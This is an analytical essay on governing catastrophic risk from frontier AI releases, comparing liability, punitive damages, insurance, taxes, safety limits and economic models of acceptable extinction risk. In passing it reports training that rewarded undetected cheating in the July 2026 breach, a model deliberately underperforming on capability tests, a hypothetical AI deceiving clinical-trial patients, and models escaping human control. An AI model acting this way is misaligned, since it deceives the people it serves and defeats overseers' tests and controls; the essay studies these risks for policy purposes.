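- The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product-liability claim for harm from AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.
- A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would expose developers to both negligence and strict-liability claims, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains.
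- On 30 September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, as reported by Grande (2026), in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.
- A week later a House Democrat published a draft to make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

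Congress is slow to act on such proposals. In late November 2026, the bipartisan bills that would impose audits and other safety duties on frontier developers had still not become law, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

The European Union abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, but a 2024 EU directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Claimants must still show that the product was defective, which may be hard if an attacker used an ability that the developer meant the model to have.

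### Harm too large for anyone to pay

Even under perfect liability law, victims can't collect more than the developer has. Weil points out in the magazine Noema that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care about causing still more harm. At $13 million per life, about 7,700 deaths would bankrupt the example developer. It would lose the same $100 billion in an attack that killed 100,000 people, so it has no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that would reduce the deaths but still leave enough to bankrupt it. No damages could be collected after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or pay.

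Weil's solution is to collect the money earlier. Courts would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, when a model causes a smaller harm that is related to a possible catastrophe. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives patients into taking part. The patients who fall ill can sue, and the deception is a warning that the system might do something much worse. The formula is in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

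> Punitive damages for one claimant = N × (claimant's loss ÷ all expected losses that victims can recover) × relevance

N is the expected harm for which nobody could recover damages in court. "Relevance" measures how much precautions against this claimant's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, compared with the average for all claimants.

In the example release, claimants could not recover $1.2 trillion of the loss. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss, N is $120 million. Suppose the model is also expected to cause $40 million of smaller, related harms. A claimant who lost $4 million, a tenth of that amount, would receive $4 million in compensation plus a tenth of N, $12 million, in punitive damages. If precautions against that injury were twice as relevant as average, the punitive damages would be $24 million. Across all such claims, the developer would expect to pay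 $120 million in punitive damages. Adding the $10 million it already expected to pay after an attack gives $130 million, the full expected loss.

The proposal has several weaknesses, some of which Weil acknowledges. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and have no precedent for basing them on harm that has not happened, so he thinks legislators are more likely to make the change. Juries would also need an estimate of N, which depends on the same unreliable probability as the original cost-benefit analysis. A developer might focus on preventing the small incidents that lead to lawsuits and do little to prevent a catastrophe, although the relevance term is meant to discourage this. Some catastrophes may also come without a smaller incident first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with such risks, and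 that it cannot make a leading developer pay for pushing its rivals to hurry.

Punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe can also bankrupt a developer and go partly unpaid, even if the catastrophe never happens. Weil suggests that a developer whose system had a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction should pay a millionth of the value of what would be lost. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $13 million, the damages would be $104 billion, more than anyone could collect from the example developer.

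These limits are central to a dispute over how much liability can do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the external harm. His case is strongest for large harms that leave the company solvent and the claimants alive. Full liability also has a drawback, because a developer that pays for all expected harm stops at 0.4% and ignores most of its users' benefits.

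### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require a developer to buy insurance before it releases a model. Weil wants the required coverage to rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. The developer would then need to convince an insurer to cover the model, and the insurer would get none of the profit from the release but would lose money if there were an attack using the model. This would help most when the developer's own managers underestimate the danger.

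In the example release, the developer could afford insurance against the full loss, but no insurer would offer it. The premium would be at least $130 million a year, a small part of the developer's profit, but the insurer would have to be able to pay $1.3 trillion after a single attack. A car insurer can pay for one driver's crash out of other drivers' premiums, but there are only a few frontier developers, and one attack would cost far more than all their premiums. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss and a probability that insurers can assess among the usual conditions for insuring a risk, and the example meets neither well.

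The cover on sale in 2026 was tiny by comparison. Munich Re, one of the largest companies that insure other insurers, offered up to $50 million against errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. It would take 26,000 such policies to cover the attack. The head of one specialist insurer said that large AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in describing a shortage. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic's insurance did not even cover all of an ordinary legal loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO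 filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Insurers have also been withdrawing from smaller AI risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far. In January 2026, however, an industry body published standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for almost any use of AI, as National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. These exclusions affect businesses that use AI as well as developers. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation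 and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants policymakers to help build a stronger market.

A law that required full cover would therefore stop the example release, however unlikely the harm, because no insurer has $1.3 trillion. A law that required $1 billion of cover would be more realistic, and it would give the insurer good reason to test the model and charge more for weak safeguards. But the insurer would lose the same $1 billion whether an attack killed 100 people or 100,000, so it would have no more reason than the developer to prevent the largest attacks in particular.

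Governments have dealt with this problem in nuclear power by limiting operators' liability. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps it at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues say this gets money to victims quickly, but point out that the cap doesn't limit the harm itself. Some people in the AI industry now want the US government to provide a similar backstop. If taxpayers covered losses above $100 billion without charging the developer, victims would be better off, but the developer's break-even point would still be 5%. To change the developer's decision, the government would have to charge a fee that rose with the risk.

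### Taxes and profit-sharing

A tax can charge a developer for harm that no court could make it pay for. Before the release, the government would estimate the expected loss that claimants could not recover and collect that amount from the developer. For the example release, the tax would be $120 million if the probability of the harm were 1 in 10,000. The developer would pay while it still has money, nobody would have to survive to make a claim, and the tax would be lower for safer models. The government could spend the revenue on defences such as vaccines.

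Somebody must still estimate the probability of harm, and a fixed formula would give developers a reason to argue for a low one. A tax on harm alone also ignores the benefits to users. At a 1-in-200 chance of attack, the expected loss is $6.5 billion. Charging the developer that amount in tax and damages would exceed its $5 billion profit and stop a release with an expected net benefit to society of $18.5 billion. The government could correct this by paying the developer for benefits it cannot charge users for, but those benefits are also hard to measure.

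Profit-sharing deals more directly with compensation. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. If the example developer shared a fifth of its profit with everyone in the world, each person would receive about 12 cents, nearly eight times the value of the risk to them. If it spent the money on health care for people who do not use its models, the release would also come closer to meeting Hansson's condition.

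Giving the public a share of profits does little to make a model safer, because the developer pays the same share on a dangerous model as on a safe one. Taking a fifth of the example developer's profit would lower its break-even point only from 5% to 4%, still more than twice society's. Profit-sharing could also weaken public oversight, because a government that received part of the profit from every release would have a financial reason to approve a risky one.

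## Which method copes better when the risk cannot be estimated reliably?

A tax on risk, an insurance premium and both decision rules need an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. In the example release, that probability is known to be 1 in 10,000. For real models, even the best estimates often have ranges spanning a factor of 100 or more.

Cost-benefit analysis can tolerate an unreliable risk estimate if the benefits are large and the possible harm has a clear upper bound, because the analyst only needs to know whether the probability of harm is above or below the break-even point. If the harm has no clear upper bound, the analysis can produce almost any result. A strict limit then works better, because a developer that cannot show that the risk is low is not allowed to release the model. But the limit will also block safe models, since nobody can yet prove that a frontier model's risk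 is below, say, one in a million.

### Why the estimates are weak

No records exist of mass-casualty attacks that used an AI model, and the data are poor even for ordinary cybercrime, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation SaferAI. Attackers publish very little, especially about failed attempts, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

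Attackers also change their methods. The criminal group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now it increasingly only steals them. Murray and colleagues warn that data more than a year old may no longer describe the current situation. Attackers will also look for ways around any safeguard a developer adds, a problem engineers don't face with mechanical failures such as valve corrosion.

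A risk model covers only the paths to harm that somebody thought of. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, give the example of engineered pathogens. Deep practical knowledge of biology could be enough to make one, but so could a general ability to learn new skills, or a talent for long-term planning and delegation. A developer that tests only for biological knowledge could miss the other two. (The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a non-profit organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, but its three writers speak only for themselves.)

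Finally, developers mostly test what a model can do, not how much harm it causes. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found no cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that linked its scores to specific threats, such as a ransomware attack run entirely by an AI model.

### Attempts to put numbers on the risk

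The SaferAI pilot study tried to link an AI model's abilities to the chance of success at one step of a cyberattack. Cybersecurity experts looked at five increasingly difficult hacking problems. For each problem, they estimated the chance that a criminal gang could create working malware using a model that could solve that problem but nothing harder. They started from a 25% chance of success without AI. Their estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest problems. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely.

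SaferAI's larger study, from December 2025, covers nine kinds of attack from start to finish. For each one, Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly damage in this way:

> Expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They then estimate how each factor would change as AI models solve harder benchmark problems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that the researchers rely on expert judgement, as nuclear regulators sometimes do, because the link between a model's ability and the harm it causes is too complex to calculate directly.

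Nine human experts made estimates for one of the nine attacks, ransomware aimed at small and medium-sized firms. For the others, the researchers had an AI model simulate five experts. The results suggest that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk from seven of the nine attacks. But where the researchers could compare the two groups, the human experts sometimes predicted an increase more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. They also assumed that attackers can get past a model's safeguards, so the figures do not measure residual risk.

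Estimates of biological risk have similarly wide ranges. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic. In his scenario, AI systems let an extra 10% of science graduates synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also help attackers plan. Without further safeguards, this raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers gave a median of 8,000, with a range of 550 to 250,000.

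Researchers have checked a few forecasts against results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

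A laboratory trial then showed an error in the other direction. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks involved in making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025, several of them without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with forecasts made beforehand by virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions:

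| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test, and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. The trial is good evidence that a high test score can be a poor guide to danger. It doesn't show that AI gives no help, since only about nine people in the two groups combined succeeded, and newer models may help more.

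The same forecasters estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

Agreement does not make an estimate accurate. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), AI models give answers close to 10% when asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, while human experts disagree on the figure. The models were trained on much of the same text, so similar answers from 200 of them are much weaker evidence than 200 independent studies would be. Their answers also rose with price, from about 7% for a typical cheap model to 13% for an expensive one.

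### How a cost-benefit total can depend on a guess

Suppose the example release were the kind of AI system Righetti imagines and would cause all of the added deaths. At $13 million per life, its $25 billion benefit would offset about 1,900 expected deaths a year. Righetti's central estimate is 12,000 added deaths, which would cost $156 billion, so an analyst would reject the release. But at the low end of the same study's range, at most 1,200 deaths, the cost would be under $16 billion and the analyst would approve it.

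The problem is worse when harms have a "fat tail", meaning that larger disasters become rarer only slowly as their size increases. Take two invented forecasts for a model. They agree on the chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people but disagree about larger ones:

| Deaths | Chance falls quickly | Expected deaths | Chance falls slowly | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
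| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1 in 4,000 | 25 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 8,000 | 125 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 billion | 0.0001 | 1 in 16,000 | 625 |

The largest disasters make up most of the total expected deaths if the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases, but hardly affect the total if it falls quickly. An analyst who stops at disasters with 10 million deaths calculates 781 expected deaths, at a cost of about $10 billion, and approves a release worth $25 billion. Adding one more row, for 100 million deaths, raises the cost to about $51 billion and reverses the decision. Nobody has data on disasters of that size, so the result depends on where the analyst decides to stop.

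A limit on societal risk avoids this problem. The extended British limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000, and both forecasts in the first row exceed it. A regulator could therefore reject the release without determining how likely the larger disasters are.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that a fat tail can even make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the "dismal theorem". It depends on three assumptions:

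- People have too little data to learn how widely future outcomes vary, and this leaves a fat tail in their forecasts even after they have used all the evidence.
- An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero.
- Nothing stops a catastrophe from pushing consumption arbitrarily close to zero.

In the usual form of the second assumption, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. If each further tenfold fall in consumption is only ten times less likely, each adds ten times as much to the expected value of a future dollar as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Taken literally,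 the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything today to be slightly better off after a catastrophe.

Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited assumptions about uncertainty and risk aversion. If consumption has a floor, or if the value of an extra dollar stops rising at some point as consumption falls, the expected loss is finite. He also objected that people do not behave as if they would pay an unlimited amount to avoid a tiny chance of ruin.

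Nordhaus is right that an analyst need not accept an infinite result. The calculated loss for the example release must be finite because each life has a fixed value and the world has about 8 billion people. But Weitzman recognised that a cap on losses removes the infinity, and he made the more practical point that the answer then depends heavily on the cap. Similarly, one extra row in the table changed the decision.

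### Why a very low limit is hard to verify

A developer that reports a risk of one in a million is relying on its analysis being correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it is not:

> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound. The developer has estimated only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its analysis is sound. Suppose that figure is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), there is a 1% chance that the analysis is unsound, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) if so:

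> P(X) = (10⁻⁶ × 0.99) + (10⁻³ × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The risk is about 11 times what the developer reported, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Assuming a 1% chance of a serious mistake isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that leading journals get. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Scientists still report risks far smaller than their error rates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist at a conference on global catastrophes who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

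The example developer would face this problem if it tried to meet the extended British limit of 1 in 10 million. Even if it calculated a risk of zero, the 1% chance of an error in its analysis would leave a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit. A second, independent argument for safety would help. If each argument had a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both were unsound would be 1 in 10,000, and the remaining risk would be 1 in 10 million, which would just meet the limit. But two arguments about an AI model are rarely independent. For example, a developer might argue that the model can't help an attacker and that its safeguards would stop one if it could, but base both claims on tests by the same team.

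Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake in an estimate close to zero is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. They agree that, in general, a mistake could just as easily make an estimate too high as too low.

Cost-benefit analysis is much less sensitive to this kind of error. The same correction raises the example release's expected harm from $130 million to about $142 million, a small change compared with the $25 billion benefit. The decision would change only if the correction raised the risk above 1.9%, as it would if the analysis had a 10% chance of being unsound and the attack had a 20% chance of happening in that case. So when the size of the harm is known, an analyst can make a reasonable decision with evidence that is too weak to prove a model meets a limit of 1 in 10 million. Showing that a model fails such a limit is far easier,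 because a rough estimate is enough when the risk is a thousand times too high.

In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI's assumption that its test environment was isolated proved wrong. According to Breakthrough Journal, the environment was poorly secured and OpenAI had deliberately disabled the standard safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI's training had also rewarded cheating that nobody detected. An analyst who assumed the isolation would work would have put the risk to outside companies near zero, because almost all of that risk came from the chance that the isolation would fail.

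Breakthrough Journal points out that developers design such tests to push models to their limits, so the breach is weak evidence about how a released model behaves with its safeguards on. It is stronger evidence that outsiders should check a developer's assumptions before relying on its risk estimate.

### The reward for low estimates

Developers have a reason to underestimate risk under either method. Collman and colleagues think this helps explain why companies avoid publishing probabilities. They argue that an honest figure could frighten investors and lead governments to intervene.

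The further a model is from passing a test, the more its developer would have to distort the risk estimate. Suppose the true chance of the attack in the example were 4%. Releasing the model would leave society $27 billion worse off, but the developer could pass a cost-benefit test by reporting a little under half the true chance. To pass the extended British limit, it would have to report a chance 400,000 times lower than the true one. A strict limit is therefore harder to cheat when a model is very dangerous, but a model just above the limit could pass with a small distortion. Under cost-benefit analysis, the developer could also exaggerate the benefits.

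Outside assessors are the obvious remedy, but they may not be independent of the developer. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what the assessor would examine and could sometimes block publication of bad results. They list proposals to reduce this influence, such as pooling funding and having a regulator assign assessors in rotation.

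### Capability thresholds and safety margins

Capability thresholds spare a company from estimating risk directly, but they can trigger safeguards too early. The laboratory trial shows that a company that required strong safeguards as soon as a model matched top virologists on a test might have imposed them before the model was of much practical use to a novice. This mistake is minor if the safeguards cost little, but serious if the company withholds the model.

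Underestimating a model's ability is the more dangerous error. Collman and colleagues stress that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Users may find better ways to prompt the model after release, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately do badly on the test. A company that treats a model's best observed result as its maximum ability will sometimes release one that has already crossed the threshold.

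A safety margin allows for some of these errors. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include one. The margin should allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and users who get around the safeguards. For instance, a developer with a limit of 1 in 10 million might have to show an estimated risk of 1 in 100 million.

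Margins work well when the inputs are slightly wrong, but not when the whole analysis is unsound. In the calculation with a 1% chance of error, cutting the developer's own estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million reduces the actual risk by only about 9%. The developer would gain far more from a second, independent analysis, or from limiting the damage if the first one is wrong, for example by releasing the model to fewer people.

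### Precautionary rules

Under a precautionary rule, decision-makers guard against serious harm without waiting for reliable evidence of how likely it is. The strictest version, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of the example release is 100,000 deaths, while the worst outcome of withholding it is the loss of $25 billion in benefits. Valued at $13 million per life, the deaths are far worse, so maximin rules out the release, even if the chance of the attack is one in a trillion.

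Cass Sunstein argues in *Maximin* (2020) that this is usually a bad rule for regulators because it ignores probability and can sacrifice large benefits to prevent something that would almost certainly never happen. He thinks it can be reasonable when the worst case is so bad, or so likely, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also justify preventing it, when the harm has a fat tail, or when nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to the outcomes. Even then, he urges caution if prevention would be very expensive or would give up a chance of enormous gains.

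The example release doesn't meet these conditions, because its probability is known and its expected harm is small. A model that might escape human control fits them better, because estimates of that risk rest on very little evidence. But maximin gives no clear guidance if withholding the model could also end in catastrophe. For example, withholding a model that could speed up a vaccine during a pandemic might, at worst, lead to millions of deaths.

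Maximin is also open to abuse, because anyone can block an action by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a larger possible disaster justifies acting on a lower probability. It replies that the objection does not apply to AI because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply works for someone who accepts those probabilities, but critics dispute their reliability.

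### Safety cases and unknown hazards

A safety case doesn't have to rest on a single number, but the safety engineer Nancy Leveson criticised the method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence to the contrary. They also cannot rule out hazards that nobody has identified. She recommended that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

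People preparing a safety case can miss a serious hazard. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that careful work would have revealed the fire hazard.

A hostile reviewer can correct much of that bias. The Nimrod's hazard was discoverable, and an independent team might have found it. Reviewers have less chance of finding a hazard that depends on an ability nobody knows a model has. The developer can only limit the damage from such a hazard, for instance by starting with a small release that it can withdraw. This provides some of the value of waiting, as long as the first surprise is not catastrophic.

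### The dispute over confidence and speculation

Collman and colleagues think the companies' confidence in their own safety frameworks is unjustified. They reviewed five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or how it would assign probabilities, and none allowed adequately for tests that miss a dangerous ability. Companies have since revised some of the frameworks, so the criticism may not fit every current version.

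Collman and colleagues want each company to publish an estimate of the total risk it creates, including risk from paths it has not identified, and to halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. This is a form of cost-benefit analysis, although they expect it to stop frontier development because they think superintelligent AI would probably end in disaster. Asking for a total is reasonable, since a list of known dangers always leaves something out. But a company's figure for unknown dangers would be mostly a guess, and outsiders would have little to check it against.

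Breakthrough Journal makes nearly the opposite complaint. Its writers distrust estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity and want people to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind claims that only seem precise. They say they have no special expertise in AI and draw on their experience of environmental predictions they consider exaggerated, but they accept that people could use AI to do terrible damage. Ziosi and colleagues share part of this concern and warn that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

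The complaint that the risk cannot be estimated reliably is a good reason to distrust a single figure such as 10%, but not to stop estimating. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that decision-makers have to rely on rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned NASA before the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster had no large trials to draw on either. A developer that releases a model without estimating its risk is still treating the risk as acceptable.

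Experiments could settle part of this dispute, as the laboratory trial did when it brought the forecasters closer together. Repeating the trial with newer models would show whether they now help novices. But researchers can't test every danger this way. Murray and colleagues note that nobody could run a realistic trial of the most capable state hackers attacking espionage targets, and no trial can measure what a future model will be able to do.

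## How large a risk of catastrophe would each method accept?

If the example release could kill everyone alive instead of 100,000 people, the loss at $13 million per life would be about $104 quadrillion, and the model's $25 billion benefit would justify up to about a 1 in 4 million chance of that happening. People who have weighed the benefits of AI as a whole get far higher acceptable risks, such as 2%, 33% or 97%. Safety limits from the chemical and nuclear industries, extended to extinction, would allow a chance of about one in a trillion a year, or far less. Cost-benefit analyses also differ from one another, because the risk each one allows depends on a few assumptions.

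### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should run an AI system that makes the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone. (This is the same economist who later estimated how much to spend on AI safety.) The answer depends on these variables:

- g is the yearly growth in consumption while the AI runs. Jones sets it at 10%, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years.
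- δ is the yearly chance of extinction, which he sets at 1% or 2%. He says these values are "completely made up".
- v is the value of a year of life, divided by what a person consumes in a year. For an average American, that is about $250,000 divided by $40,000, or roughly 6.

Another year of use brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ × v. Society should therefore stop when the two are equal:

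> v = g ÷ δ

With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, society stops when v reaches 10. v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they would give up more money for an extra year of life. How quickly v rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with γ. This parameter plays the same role as η in Weitzman's theorem. Economists call the case γ = 1 logarithmic utility.

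| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Consumption when society stops | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half as much | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | A quarter as much | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | An eighth as much | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

In the logarithmic case, v rises by 4 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, v rises almost in proportion to consumption, so it reaches 10 after consumption has grown by just 57%.

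If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop once v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, society should never switch the AI on, for any γ in the table. Doubling this one invented number cuts the accepted risk in the logarithmic case from 33% to zero. Jones says he is not trying to give an exact answer, and it would be a mistake to quote the 33% as one.

When γ is above 1, consumption can improve a person's life only up to a limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) remarks that people need more years to enjoy what they have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so the same reasoning implies that they should accept a higher risk than rich people.

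### The effect of longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when society adopts the AI. If humanity survives, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year permanently, or consumption becomes infinite at once. The AI may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest risks worth taking are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
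|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes the accepted risk, while longer lives raise it to more than 25%. This is because extra wealth is worth less and less to people who already have plenty, but extra years of life are in the same unit as the years that extinction would take away. Anyone who uses this model to defend a 25% risk must therefore also defend the medical forecast that AI will halve death rates for everybody.

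Jones points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk. His model also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include that option. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, his results showed that a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

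A risk can be low enough to accept and still be worth spending a lot to reduce. A 1% risk is below every limit in the table, yet Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending would justify a large effort to reduce it. He compares the danger with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The investment writer Klement reports that one version of the calculation justifies spending 5.9% of output a year even if the spending removes only a fifth of the risk. The figure can reach 29.5% if people also value the lives of their descendants. In Gilson's 2026 article for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give an exact number.

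### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Critics such as Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, have compared the race to build more powerful systems to Russian roulette (Fortune, 2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the comparison. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon unless medicine improves enormously.

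He counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligent AI could cure ageing, their yearly risk of death might stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which would give them 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

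This result depends heavily on how many years of life AI would add. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Discounting at 3% a year also lowers the highest acceptable risk, from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then add almost no value.

The 97% also assumes that the only choices are to launch now or never. Bostrom goes on to let safety research reduce the risk while people wait. A year's wait is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk of dying from something else in the meantime. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

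> (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate today (1 in 40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table combines this formula with the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
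| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Bostrom's model justifies launching at a risk near 97% only if waiting would not reduce the risk. If safety research halves the risk every year, launching is not justified at any risk above 3.4%. He expects this research to go fastest once the system is built, because researchers can then test it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point, then pausing for some months or a few years before deployment.

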